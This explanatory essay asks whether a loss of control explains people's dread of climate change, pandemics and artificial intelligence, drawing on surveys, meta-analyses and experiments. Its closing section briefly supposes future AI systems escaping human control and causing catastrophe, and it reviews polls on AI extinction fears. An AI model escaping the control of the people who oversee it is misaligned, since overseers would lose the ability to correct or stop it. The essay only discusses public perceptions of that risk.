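*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known survey of climate anxiety. It covered 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, 1,000 in each of ten countries. 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 84% were at least moderately worried. More than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives.

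Powerlessness was common, but so were several other feelings. Climate change made 67% of respondents feel afraid, 67% sad, 57% angry, 56% powerless and 50% guilty. Most (58.5%) also agreed that their own government or others were betraying them or future generations.

If powerlessness were the main source of fear, the countries with the most powerless young people should also have the most frightened ones. The results for four of the countries fit this only loosely:

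| Country | Felt powerless | Felt afraid |
|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 67% |
| Philippines | 64% | 90% |
| United States | 48% | 54% |
| Nigeria | 43% | 66% |

Young people in France and Nigeria were about equally likely to be afraid, although the French were far more likely to feel powerless. Young Filipinos were slightly less likely than the French to feel powerless but much more likely to be afraid, perhaps because typhoons and coastal floods already threaten their country. Across all ten countries, the correlation between the percentage who felt powerless and the percentage who were afraid is about 0.6. This gives some support to the control hypothesis, but with only ten countries, a correlation of this size could be due to chance.

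Hickman and colleagues paid more attention to governments. They built a "betrayal" scale from six questions about how far government responses made people feel anguished, abandoned, afraid, angry, ashamed or belittled. People who scored higher on it were more worried about climate change (a correlation of 0.43). But someone who is afraid of climate change will probably be afraid when thinking about climate policy too, so the scale partly measures the distress it is supposed to explain. A separate score for negative beliefs about governments, such as that they can't be trusted, was more weakly correlated with worry (0.21).

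Feeling reassured by governments had no correlation with worry about climate change (0.01), and reassured people reported slightly more harm to their daily lives (0.21). If people dread climate change because they have lost proxy control, those who feel reassured should worry less. Hickman and colleagues suggest that the reassured may include both people who were never worried and worried people who approve of what governments are doing. Differences between countries could also explain the results. Young people in India and the Philippines felt more reassured than those elsewhere, and about three quarters of them said their feelings about the climate harmed their daily lives.

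The survey has other limits. Respondents came from online panels, and most questions allowed only "yes", "no" or "prefer not to say", so the answers don't distinguish a passing worry from constant dread. Avaaz, a campaigning organization, paid for the survey, though it had no role in the analysis. However, respondents did not know the topic when they agreed to take part, so the survey shouldn't have attracted mainly people who were already concerned.

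Later surveys have found similar levels of worry. In *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults*, Lewandowski, Clayton and colleagues (2024) reported on a 2023 survey of 15,793 Americans aged 16 to 25, again funded by Avaaz. Of these, 57.9% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 38.3% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. Those who reported more kinds of severe weather where they lived were more distressed, whichever political party they supported. Worried people may notice or remember more bad weather, but their distress may also be partly a response to evidence of climate change.

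*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* surveyed young Australians and found that 71.5% did not believe their actions were making a difference to climate change. "Powerless" was their third most strongly reported feeling, after "concerned" and "worried", while "scared" was near the bottom. People can apparently feel powerless about the climate without feeling much fear.

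### How perceived control compares with other causes

In 2025 Clara Kühner and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 94 studies of climate anxiety, with about 170,000 participants in 27 countries. *What is 'climate anxiety'?* (Dunne, 2025) lists the people most likely to report it, and does not include those with a weak sense of control. The list includes younger adults, women, people on the political left, people concerned about nature or the future, and people who have experienced the effects of climate change. Scientists, journalists and others who regularly encounter information about the climate are also more anxious.

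Climate anxiety is also correlated with believing that the threat is real and that climate scientists agree about it, according to idw's *Study* (2025), a press release from Leipzig University. We would expect this if people were responding to evidence. But anxious people may seek out climate news, and the meta-analysis combined correlations, which can't show whether the beliefs or the anxiety came first.

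Kühner's team tested whether climate anxiety was just general anxiety. Its links with age, gender and environmental behavior remained after they allowed for general anxiety, so it seems to be distinct. Temperament may still matter. *Determinants of climate anxiety and willingness for climate-friendly behavioral change* describes a survey of about 470 German students that compared many possible causes in one statistical model. Students with a general tendency to be anxious were more anxious about the climate, as were those who thought they knew a lot about its effects or saw it as a threat to their own health. Action efficacy, the belief that acting makes a difference, had no significant association with climate anxiety in the same model.

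That comparison may understate the evidence for the control hypothesis. If students who feel powerless see a greater threat to their health, and this makes them anxious, then holding perceived threat constant will hide part of the effect of feeling powerless. A strong direct link between feeling powerless and anxiety would probably have shown up anyway.

### Why efficacy can go with more anxiety

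Studies disagree even on whether distress about climate change goes with a stronger or weaker sense of control. *Evidence for motivated control*, by Hanss, Ogunbode and colleagues, surveyed people in several countries and found that those with more negative emotions about climate change believed more strongly that they, and people collectively, could do something about it. They were also more likely to take action. By contrast, *Psychometric properties of the German Hogg Eco-Anxiety scale* cites research in which more anxious people had less confidence in their own ability to act.

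The positive link may exist because distress makes people want to believe they can help, which Hanss and colleagues call motivated control. If they are right, the nurse may become convinced that recycling matters because believing otherwise is too upsetting. Her belief in her own control would then result from her dread and be partly an illusion. Concern may also lead people to act, and seeing others act alongside them may raise their collective efficacy.

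Action might relieve distress as well. Someone who joins a campaign because she is frightened may become less frightened after joining. If surveyed on the day she joins, she would report high anxiety and high efficacy, but a year later she might report lower anxiety and even higher efficacy. Both processes could operate in the same person, and a single survey can't separate them.

Surveys may also link efficacy to more worry because they include people who don't take climate change seriously. Suppose 100 people think climate change is a hoax and acting on it is pointless, and their average worry is 1 out of 10. Another 100 accept that it is real but think action is hopeless, and their average is 8. A final 100 accept that it is real and think action can work, and their average is 6. Among people who accept that climate change is real, those who think action can work worry less. But the two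 groups who think action is pointless average (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5, which is below 6, so the survey as a whole would link efficacy to more worry.

Results may also depend on the kind of anxiety that researchers measure. *Scoping review*, which covers studies of young people, points out that terms such as "climate anxiety", "worry" and "distress" overlap and are defined inconsistently. Some definitions emphasize emotions or thoughts, and others trouble functioning. In a second survey, of German citizens, Hanss and colleagues found that individual efficacy was more strongly linked to worry that helps people cope than to less helpful kinds. People who act on their worry probably do feel more capable than people who only lose sleep over it.

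### Experiments on control over the climate

*Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior* (Erika Salomon, Jesse Preston and Melanie Tannenbaum, 2017) came close to testing whether low control causes dread. Some participants read that individual actions, such as turning down the heating, make no meaningful difference to the climate. They then saw saving energy as less of a moral matter and had less intention of doing it. In another experiment, participants who read this message reported using more energy a week later.

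The experiment is good evidence that low perceived control can make people disengage. The researchers studied moral judgments and energy use, so their results don't show whether people felt dread. People who stop seeing a problem as their responsibility might even feel better.

Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding studied distress more directly in *A Cautionary Note about Messages of Hope* (2016) by giving people either optimistic or pessimistic news about global carbon emissions. The optimistic news lowered distress, as expected if signs of collective control are comforting. But it also lowered people's estimates of the risk and their motivation to cut emissions. Progress on emissions is a good reason to think the danger is smaller, so the news may have comforted people without changing how much control they felt.

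### Fear appeals

Campaigners and health officials often use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger to persuade people to act. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when these messages work. According to the model, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore the message.

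If the threat seems serious, people become afraid and judge whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they are able to do it (self-efficacy). Those who think they can protect themselves try to control the danger, while those who think they can't protect themselves try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the message as manipulation.

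Climate change is an awkward case for the model. The nurse can easily eat less meat, so her self-efficacy is high, but that won't stop the sea from flooding Rotterdam, so the response efficacy is low. The model therefore predicts that a frightening message about her diet will lead her to avoid the subject. A message about a national flood program might work better, provided she thinks her vote or campaign work could help bring it about.

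The model also complicates the control hypothesis. If low efficacy leads people to avoid a threat, some of those who feel most powerless will appear calm in surveys while others are full of dread. The two groups could cancel out, leaving no correlation between control and anxiety. Getting used to each new level of warming is another psychological cause of calm.

Two meta-analyses support the model in part. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by 0.29 standard deviations on average, a fairly small effect. Messages that also told people they could do something effective had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. Including this information seems to help, but frightening messages without it still worked a little, and the meta-analysis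 found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok set much stricter criteria in *Threatening Communication* (2013), including only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people actually did. In the six studies that qualified, a greater threat changed behavior only when efficacy was high, as Witte's model predicts. But six studies are not many, and most research on fear appeals concerns health, where one person's actions can greatly affect their own risk.

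Some evidence suggests that climate anxiety can make people hesitate. In *Climate change anxiety selectively predicts implicit motor freezing during pro-environmental choices*, 61 people did a task that earned money for either themselves or an environmental organization, while researchers tracked their mouse movements. Those whose climate anxiety interfered more with daily life paused more, especially when making environmental choices. The researchers interpret the pauses as a sign of helplessness, but people may also pause because they care about a decision.

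### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

The largest experiment on climate messages, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One intervention used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to make people feel bad.

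Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share information on social media about cutting emissions. They could then do up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid for one real tree for every page a participant completed.

The gloomy messages increased willingness to share by 12.1% compared with the control group, more than any other intervention. But people who read them planted fewer trees. Among people who already doubted climate change, the messages also reduced support for climate policies.

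Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that learned helplessness might explain the tree-planting result. Planting a few trees may seem futile to someone who has just read about an overwhelming catastrophe. This would fit Witte's model, since posting on social media takes much less effort than searching for digits for half an hour.

However, people also planted fewer trees after writing a letter to someone in a future generation, and after a message inviting them to join others in taking action. Neither was meant to make the problem seem hopeless. The interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. When the researchers allowed for the time each intervention took, five of the others increased tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. Time therefore explains part of the reduction, and helplessness might explain some of the rest.

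Emphasizing personal control may not get people to act either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, which similarly compares many strategies, found that giving people feedback on their carbon footprints did not change their behavior. Such feedback focuses on the household, where people have the least control over the climate.

### Grief, guilt and injustice

People may be distressed about the climate for reasons that have little to do with control, such as grief, which for some people is stronger than fear. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* found that 83% of those interviewed in the Galápagos Islands expressed sadness and loss, while 70% expressed fear or worry. The psychologist Charles Ogunbode, quoted by Dunne, argues that "climate anxiety" is a Western idea that doesn't suit every culture. He cites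 research in which anger and grief were more prominent in Turkey, while young people in three African countries mostly felt a kind of helpless pessimism.

Grief over a dead coral reef doesn't depend on whether anyone could have saved it, but that grief is about the past, so it isn't dread. Grief and dread overlap when people mourn something they expect to lose. The young people in the Galápagos often felt fatalistic and frustrated at being helpless as well as sad. In such cases a lack of control may turn sadness into dread, because people who thought the loss was avoidable would have less reason to mourn it in advance.

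Guilt fits the control hypothesis worse, because people who feel guilty usually think they could have acted differently. In *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change*, an interview study in two countries, a 12-year-old American felt guilty for not having done much to prevent climate change. Another participant was frustrated with people who excuse themselves by saying "it's beyond my control". Learning that her emissions make almost no difference should relieve the nurse if her dread comes mainly from guilt, but make her feel worse if it comes mainly from powerlessness.

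Injustice is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from loss of control, because governments that fail to act both leave people unprotected and wrong them. The young people in those interviews were often angry that adults and earlier generations had not acted. Professionals interviewed for *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of mental health services, linked young people's hopelessness to mistrust of governments, and one thought this might be why some doubt that voting makes much difference. This is an outsider's impression, but it describes a loss of both proxy control and collective efficacy, as well as a sense of injustice.

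Researchers could separate anger at injustice from dread by asking people to imagine the same amount of warming in two scenarios. In one, the government does everything it can to cut emissions and fails. In the other, it could succeed but doesn't try. If people feel more betrayed in the second scenario but dread the future equally in both, injustice explains their anger better than it explains their dread.

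## Is loss of control what people dread about pandemics?

People have more personal control over a pandemic than over the climate. The nurse in Rotterdam can't keep the sea from rising, but she can lower her risk of infection by wearing a mask. Suppose that in one week of an outbreak she has a 3% chance of catching the virus at work without a mask and a 1% chance with one. The mask's ΔP for infection is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02, which cuts her risk by two thirds.

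But the amount of virus on the ward depends on other people. If ten times as many of her patients become infectious, her weekly risk with a mask rises to almost 10%, more than three times her earlier risk without one. When she says the pandemic is out of control, she could mean that she can't protect herself or that nobody is stopping the spread.

### What "under control" means

Epidemiologists describe the course of an outbreak with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. A simple version is:

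R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious × share of people who can still catch the virus

An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. With 10 contacts a day, a 5% chance of infection per contact, 5 infectious days and nobody immune, R is 10 × 0.05 × 5 × 1 = 2.5. A hundred infected people infect 250 others, who infect 625, and the fifth round brings about 9,800 new cases. If R is 0.8, the fifth round brings only about 33. Exponential growth bias makes it hard to imagine how fast cases grow when R is above 1.

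If the nurse cuts her contacts from ten a day to four, her own exposure falls by 60%, but the city's R hardly changes. If everyone does the same, R falls to 4 × 0.05 × 5 × 1 = 1, and the outbreak stops growing.

Officials often call an outbreak "under control" when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is below 1. But R can also fall below 1 without anyone controlling the outbreak, because enough people have caught the virus and become immune. R also shows whether an outbreak is growing or shrinking, not how large it is. A city with 50,000 infectious people and an R of 0.9 is more dangerous for a nurse this week than one with five infectious people and an R of 2. An official could therefore be right to call the first city's outbreak under control even though a nurse there has good reason to be frightened.

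### Personal and collective efficacy in ten countries

Dryhurst, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 around the world*, surveyed 6,991 people in ten countries between mid-March and mid-April 2020. They combined answers about how worried people were, how serious the disease was, and how likely they and others were to catch it into one score for perceived risk. They then estimated how much each of several beliefs and experiences contributed to differences in that score:

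| What people reported | Perceived risk | Share of differences explained |
|---|---|---|
| Individualistic views, such as that government interferes too much | Lower | 4.8% |
| Willingness to bear costs for the good of others | Higher | 3.2% |
| Having had COVID-19, or suspecting it | Higher | 2.3% |
| Belief that their own actions to limit the spread make a difference | Higher | 1.6% |
| Belief that their country's actions make a difference | Lower | 0.4% |

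The result for collective efficacy fits the control hypothesis, but it is fragile because the effect is much smaller without adjustment for trust, personal efficacy and the other factors. Dryhurst and colleagues calculated each belief's share by multiplying its standardized effect by its simple correlation with perceived risk. For collective efficacy the effect was −0.15 and the share was 0.0041, so the simple correlation must have been only about −0.03. Before adjustment, people who had confidence in their country's measures saw almost as much risk as people who didn't.

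The result for personal efficacy counts against the hypothesis, because people who thought their own actions mattered saw more risk. However, the question was about limiting the spread of the virus, not about avoiding infection oneself. Worried people probably take more precautions and may then want to believe that those precautions work, as people distressed about the climate may do.

The score also mixes worry with estimates of likelihood, so it can't show whether low efficacy produced dread or just a higher estimate. A higher estimate might be correct if a country's measures weren't working.

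### Control and distress during COVID-19

Worry rose quickly in the early weeks. *Web-Based Single Session Intervention for Perceived Control Over Anxiety During COVID-19* cites two national surveys of Americans in 2020. In mid-March, 32% said that worry about the virus had harmed their mental health, and about two weeks later 45% did. According to the paper, some of the increased worry was appropriate to the situation.

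Researchers have studied depression more thoroughly. *The association between the sense of control and depression* (Msetfi, Kornbrot and Halbrook, 2024) reviewed 20 studies from the pandemic with 27,685 participants. In the 16 studies of adequate quality, people with a weaker sense of control were more depressed, with an average correlation of 0.41. The link was stronger when measures of control included obstacles in people's way than when they covered only people's own effectiveness.

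Most of these studies asked about control over life in general, and people who felt they had little were often depressed. The few studies that asked about control over the illness found a much weaker link. Among 1,380 Americans, the correlation between personal control over COVID-19 and depression was −0.03, although these participants were already mildly to moderately depressed, which may have hidden a link. In an Indian study, the correlation was −0.14.

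Lockdowns may help to explain the difference. A lockdown can increase collective control by bringing R below 1, while taking away people's control over where they go and whom they see. Msetfi and colleagues describe a Saudi study in which greater restrictions were linked to depressive symptoms only among people with a weak sense of control. *Immediate and delayed psychological effects of province-wide lockdown and personal quarantine* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) similarly reports that after two months, lockdown in China had caused more distress among people with less personal control. Some people who said they had lost control during the pandemic may have meant control over their daily lives rather than over the disease.

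Studies that follow the same people over time are better evidence about causes, but few exist. One surveyed 1,143 American adults in spring 2019 and again in April 2020, and found that depression had risen. Msetfi and colleagues report that the correlation between depression and control was −0.17 before the pandemic and −0.47 during it. We would expect this if a sense of control protects people mainly when something threatens them, as it seems to in the stress experiments. But across the whole review, the link between control and depression was no stronger when and where more people had COVID-19.

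Another study surveyed 292 Americans three times between April and June 2020. Those who felt more in control of their goals were less depressed throughout, but their sense of control did not predict how their depression changed. This could mean that people who feel in control are generally less depressed, whether or not there is a pandemic. Two months may also have been too short to see an effect, especially as depression was falling in the group as a whole.

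Ferreira, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *The role of sense of control and locus of control*, reviewed nine studies of anxiety and depression and found that people who felt less in control generally had more of both. Only three of the studies followed people over time. One of these, *Sense of Control and Depression during Public Health Restrictions*, surveyed people in Ireland after about two years of restrictions and again once the government had lifted them. This timing made it possible to study what happens when people regain control, but only 47 of the 314 participants returned for the second survey.

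Other evidence has similar weaknesses. In *Internal Locus of Control and Sense of Coherence Decrease*, 727 German social work students and professionals rated their belief in their own influence at 3.4 out of 5 in early 2021 and at 4.1 for the time before the pandemic. They gave both ratings in 2021, and people having a bad year may remember the past as better than it was. *Locus of control moderates the association of COVID-19 stress*, which surveyed 2,752 people in Norway and German-speaking countries, found a weaker link between pandemic stress and general distress among those who believed they influenced their own lives. It surveyed them only once, so distress may instead have weakened that belief.

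### Does dread lower the sense of control?

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2023) proposed in *How Does COVID-19 Risk Perception Affect Sense of Control?* that dread comes before powerlessness, because perceived risk makes people anxious about death and this anxiety lowers their sense of control. They tested the idea in six studies with 2,202 Chinese adults.

In one experiment, 307 people watched a 90-second video of either mainly bad or mainly good COVID-19 news. The bad-news group agreed with 75% of the statements on a death anxiety scale, such as "I am very afraid to die", compared with 57% in the good-news group. They also rated their sense of control lower, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 5.0. The control questions were about life in general, so the news affected more than people's views about the virus.

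This supports the first link of the control hypothesis, that a threat lowers perceived control. But nobody in the experiment watched neutral news, so the good news may have raised people's sense of control while the bad news left it unchanged.

Huang and colleagues tested whether death anxiety itself lowers the sense of control by asking 161 people to read a story about someone who finds a lump and learns that it is cancer, or about someone who needs dental surgery. The cancer group felt less in control (4.6 compared with 5.0). But people can do less about cancer than about a bad tooth, so the cancer story may have lowered their sense of control directly rather than through fear of death.

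In the last study, 835 people reported their sense of risk, then their death anxiety two weeks later, and then their sense of control after another two weeks. The results fit the proposed order. But the researchers measured each only once, so people who felt powerless at the end may have felt just as powerless at the start.

Huang and colleagues also tested the order that the control hypothesis predicts, in which low control raises death anxiety. That path was also significant but smaller, so they preferred their own order. The comparison doesn't settle which order is right, because a less accurately measured step will usually seem to have a smaller effect. Dread and powerlessness may well increase each other. If so, a correlation of 0.41 overstates the effect of either on the other.

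*Health anxiety, perceived risk and perceived control in following recommended preventive measures*, a Romanian study from the first lockdown, notes that taking precautions may make people feel in control, not the other way round.

### Fear of death

If Huang and colleagues are right, people dread pandemics mainly because they are afraid of dying. The best-known theory about the fear of death is terror management theory, which the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people manage this fear by believing in their culture's values and trying to live up to them, which makes them part of something that will outlast them. A pandemic would then be frightening because it constantly reminds people that they will die.

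In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about something merely unpleasant, such as dental pain. Terror management theory predicts that, after a short delay, the first group will defend their culture more strongly, for instance by disliking someone who criticizes their country. In *Two Decades of Terror Management Theory* (2010), Brian Burke and colleagues combined 277 such experiments and found a moderate effect.

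The theory's findings have since proved hard to replicate. *Many Labs 4* (2022) repeated a 1994 experiment at 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants in total. Writing about death had no detectable effect on how participants judged people who had written pro-American and anti-American essays, whether or not the laboratories had used advice from the original researchers. Pyszczynski and two colleagues objected that the study included laboratories with fewer participants than its plan required, and that the effect did appear among larger laboratories that followed the advice. Even if they are right, an effect that depends on such choices is unlikely to explain why millions of people dreaded a virus.

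People in a pandemic may still fear dying, even though these failures count against a theory of how people defend themselves from that fear. Dryhurst's survey allows a rough check of whether people's own chance of dying determined their fear, because older people and men were more likely to die of COVID-19. Both results suggest it didn't: age had almost no relationship with perceived risk once other factors were held constant, and men saw less risk than women. However, older people may have had fewer contacts, and many people feared more for their relatives than for themselves.

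The fear of death may also be partly a fear of lacking control. Immo Fritsche, Eva Jonas and Thomas Fankhänel tested this in *The role of control motivation in mortality salience effects on ingroup support and defense* (2008). People who thought about death supported their own group more, but not if they imagined a death whose circumstances they had chosen themselves. This suggests that lack of control, rather than death itself, explains the effect. However, the study used the same kind of experiment that later failed to replicate.

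### Fatalism about infection

Believing that a virus is very dangerous can make precautions seem pointless. Jesper Akesson and colleagues tested this in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. Participants thought the virus was far more infectious than experts did. The researchers showed some of them a low expert estimate and others a high one, which partly corrected their beliefs. People who then believed the virus was more infectious tended to be less willing to keep their distance from others.

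This could be sensible reasoning from a false belief. Suppose someone has 20 risky encounters a month and can cut them to 10:

- If each encounter carries a 2% chance of infection, the monthly risk falls from 33% to 18%, a benefit of 15 percentage points.
- If each carries a 30% chance, the risk falls from 99.9% to 97%, a benefit of only 3 points.

In the second case, a person may reasonably decide that staying at home isn't worth it. The same belief also makes collective action look hopeless. To stop an outbreak with an R of 2.5, people have to cut their contacts by 60%, but someone who thinks R is 20 will conclude the cut has to be 95%.

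In this experiment, an exaggerated estimate of the danger lowers perceived control, which is the reverse of what the control hypothesis proposes. The experiment concerned willingness to act, so it does not show whether fatalists were full of dread or had stopped worrying.

People who think a disease is serious can still believe that masks help, and fatalism was probably not the usual response. In all ten countries in Dryhurst's study, people who saw more risk reported taking more precautions, such as washing their hands and wearing masks, with an overall correlation of 0.28.

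### Was panic buying panic?

In March 2020, shoppers in many countries found shelves empty of pasta and toilet paper. Newspapers printed photographs of overloaded trolleys and called it panic buying. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied records of British households' purchases. Demand for goods that keep well rose sharply before the lockdown, mainly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount bought per trip rose only a little.

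Such small changes can empty a shop's shelves. Suppose 1,000 households each buy one pack of toilet paper every four weeks, so the shop sells 250 packs a week. If they all try to buy their next pack this week, the shop needs 1,000, and most households will find the shelf bare even though none tried to buy more than one pack.

Buying early can also be reasonable. If storing an extra pack is a nuisance worth €2 and running out would be one worth €20, buying makes sense when the chance of a shortage is above 2/20, or 10%. A shopper who sees others filling their trolleys has good reason to think the chance is higher. Each person's purchase then makes a shortage more likely for everyone else, as in a bank run.

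Some of the buying was less reasonable. *Social values, self- and collective efficacy explaining behaviours in coping with Covid-19*, a study of the first ten days of confinement in Spain, suggests that when masks and gloves seemed scarce, self-protection may have turned into buying out of selfishness or irrational fear. Selfish buying without an urge to flee is still not panic.

Some people may have stocked up to feel in control of something. If so, those who felt least in control should have bought the most, including goods that nobody expected to run out. The Romanian study gives a reason to doubt this, because health anxiety was linked to excessive precautions particularly among people with a stronger sense of control. Anxious people who feel powerless may see no point in preparing.

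### Support for tracking technology

People who can't control a virus may want the government to control it for them. Compensatory control theory implies that people who feel powerless should welcome surveillance because they expect it to bring order. Wnuk, Oleksy and Maison (2020) tested this in two Polish surveys in March 2020, reported in *The acceptance of Covid-19 tracking technologies*.

The first survey covered 1,046 people as Poland introduced its first restrictions. Those who said the outbreak had made them feel less in control were more likely to agree that the authorities should have the right to control people's movements with sensors and apps. The standardized effect of feeling less in control was 0.28, compared with 0.09 for fear of infection.

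The second survey, of 1,680 Facebook users, began less than a week later and asked about five specific technologies, such as cameras with facial recognition. This time, lack of control had an effect of only 0.07 on support, compared with 0.16 for personal threat, 0.26 for authoritarian views and −0.19 for valuing freedom over official advice. Lack of control was also more closely linked to support among people with authoritarian views.

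The two surveys' results may differ because the first measured threat with only two yes-or-no questions, which could have understated its importance. The second sample was mostly young women, so it was less like the Polish population. Together, the surveys suggest that feeling powerless made some people more willing to accept tracking, but that their politics probably mattered more.

People may want a tracking app because it could protect them from infection, rather than because they have a psychological need for order. If an app finds infected people sooner, they meet fewer others while infectious and so infect fewer people. Wnuk and colleagues did not ask whether participants thought the technology would work. Researchers could describe to participants two apps that impose the same rules, only one of which reduces infections. People who want protection should support only the effective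 app, while people who mainly want order might support both.

### Dread of the next pandemic

The nurse now worries less about COVID-19 than about the next pandemic. Most studies are of people living through a pandemic, and even Ferreira's review, published in January 2026, includes only data collected between March 2020 and May 2023. Fear of a future outbreak may differ because people have no infection rate to check and no precaution to take today.

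Living through one epidemic could make the next seem more manageable. Dryhurst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people in Asia saw more risk from bird flu than Europeans did, but still did not consider the risk high. The earlier researchers speculated that the experience of SARS, which health authorities had contained in 2003, had convinced people in Asia that new epidemics could be controlled. This resembles the immunization effect in dogs that had first learned to escape shocks.

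COVID-19 may have led some people to doubt that their society can act together against a pandemic. In *5 Years Later* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 72% of Americans thought the pandemic had done more to drive their country apart than to bring it together. If dread depends on collective efficacy, these people should fear a new pandemic more than other Americans do, even if they came through the last one unharmed.

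Researchers could test whether control makes the difference by comparing nurses from different hospital wards, much as Seligman and Maier compared dogs that had received the same shocks. Some wards had enough masks from the beginning, while others ran short but had similar numbers of deaths. If control protects people, the nurses who had enough masks should dread the next pandemic less. Researchers would also have to account for infections among the staff, because nurses without masks were in more danger as well as less in control.

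## Is loss of control what people dread about artificial intelligence?

When the nurse in Rotterdam dreads a flood, she fears the water, and a lack of control is one reason it might reach her. With AI, losing control is itself one of the harms that experts predict. If she says she dreads AI because humans are losing control of it, she may be describing what she expects to happen rather than a feeling that makes her expect it.

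Someone can raise their estimate of the danger for this reason without feeling any emotion. Suppose the nurse thinks AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if people lose control of it and a 2% chance if they don't. If she puts the chance of losing control at 10%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 6.8%. If the news convinces her that the chance of losing control is 30%, the overall chance rises to 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 16.4%. Her estimate has more than doubled, although her own power over AI, which is almost none, hasn't changed.

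The belief that AI will escape human control and the feeling of being powerless can also occur separately. An engineer who can shut down every system in her laboratory may feel in control at work and still expect a future system to escape. A shopkeeper may feel powerless because a bank's software refused him a loan, without ever having thought about AI escaping.

Many people fear that somebody will control AI and use it to harm others. A government could use it to watch its citizens, for example, or a criminal could use it to empty bank accounts. In both cases the AI does what its user wants, though the victims have less control over their own lives.

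### How survey wording confuses the two

To find out whether low control causes fear of AI, researchers have to measure the two separately. Suppose a fear questionnaire has five statements, one of which is that AI will escape human control, and a control questionnaire has the single statement that people can keep AI under control. A hundred people who feel no fear fill in both. Forty of them think, on technical grounds, that AI will escape, so they score 1 for fear and disagree with the control statement. The other 60 score 0 for fear and agree with the control statement. Fear scores and low control are then perfectly correlated, although nobody is afraid.

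Some definitions have the same problem. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a psychiatric review, defines AI anxiety broadly as fear, anxiety and stress that come from too little understanding of AI's effects and development, or too little control over them. A researcher who adopts this definition can't discover that a lack of control causes AI anxiety, because the definition already includes that cause.

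A survey can also create a fear of AI by mentioning AI. In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) gave 300 people in Saudi Arabia an existing yes-or-no questionnaire about death, guilt, emptiness and similar worries, adding only a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. They reported that 96% of participants feared death, and took this as a sign of near-universal anxiety about mortality as AI advances.

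But 48% of the participants had said they were unaware of recent AI developments such as ChatGPT. Many people probably ignored the added phrase and described how they felt about death in general. The researchers could have tested the effect of the phrase by leaving it out for half the participants. Also, 82% answered "no" to a statement that they knew life had meaning. This is so surprising that a confusing question or a recording error seems more likely than mass despair.

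### What Americans fear in late 2026

Polls usually ask about AI more directly, but their results also depend on the wording. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, reports that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. Of the 1,202 respondents, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

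Two weeks earlier, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) had reported a poll in which about two thirds saw a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. Pollsters got lower figures when they asked about technology in general, as in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, or about what was likely to happen. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the survey with the lowest figure, which covered 3,008 registered voters.

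| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | They were concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Express Tribune | There was a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| YouGov | They were concerned that a technology would end the human race | 41% |
| Jain | Humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |

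These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned about it and still not call it likely. Surveys of the same public can therefore lead to opposite headlines, such as The Express Tribune's and PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*. None of the four questions distinguishes the belief that people will lose control of AI from a feeling of powerlessness.

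People can also expect a catastrophe without giving it much priority. In the survey that Jain describes, 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name it. About two in every 27 voters who thought extinction likely named AI (7%), hardly more than the 5 or 6% among everyone else. A list of political priorities doesn't measure dread, since a voter may dread extinction and still put the rent first. But the result is a reason not to assume that people who think a risk is high are distressed by it.

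According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, even though AI systems have become far more capable. People may have got used to each new system, much as they get used to unusual weather. But the question was about daily life, and opinions about more distant dangers may have changed more.

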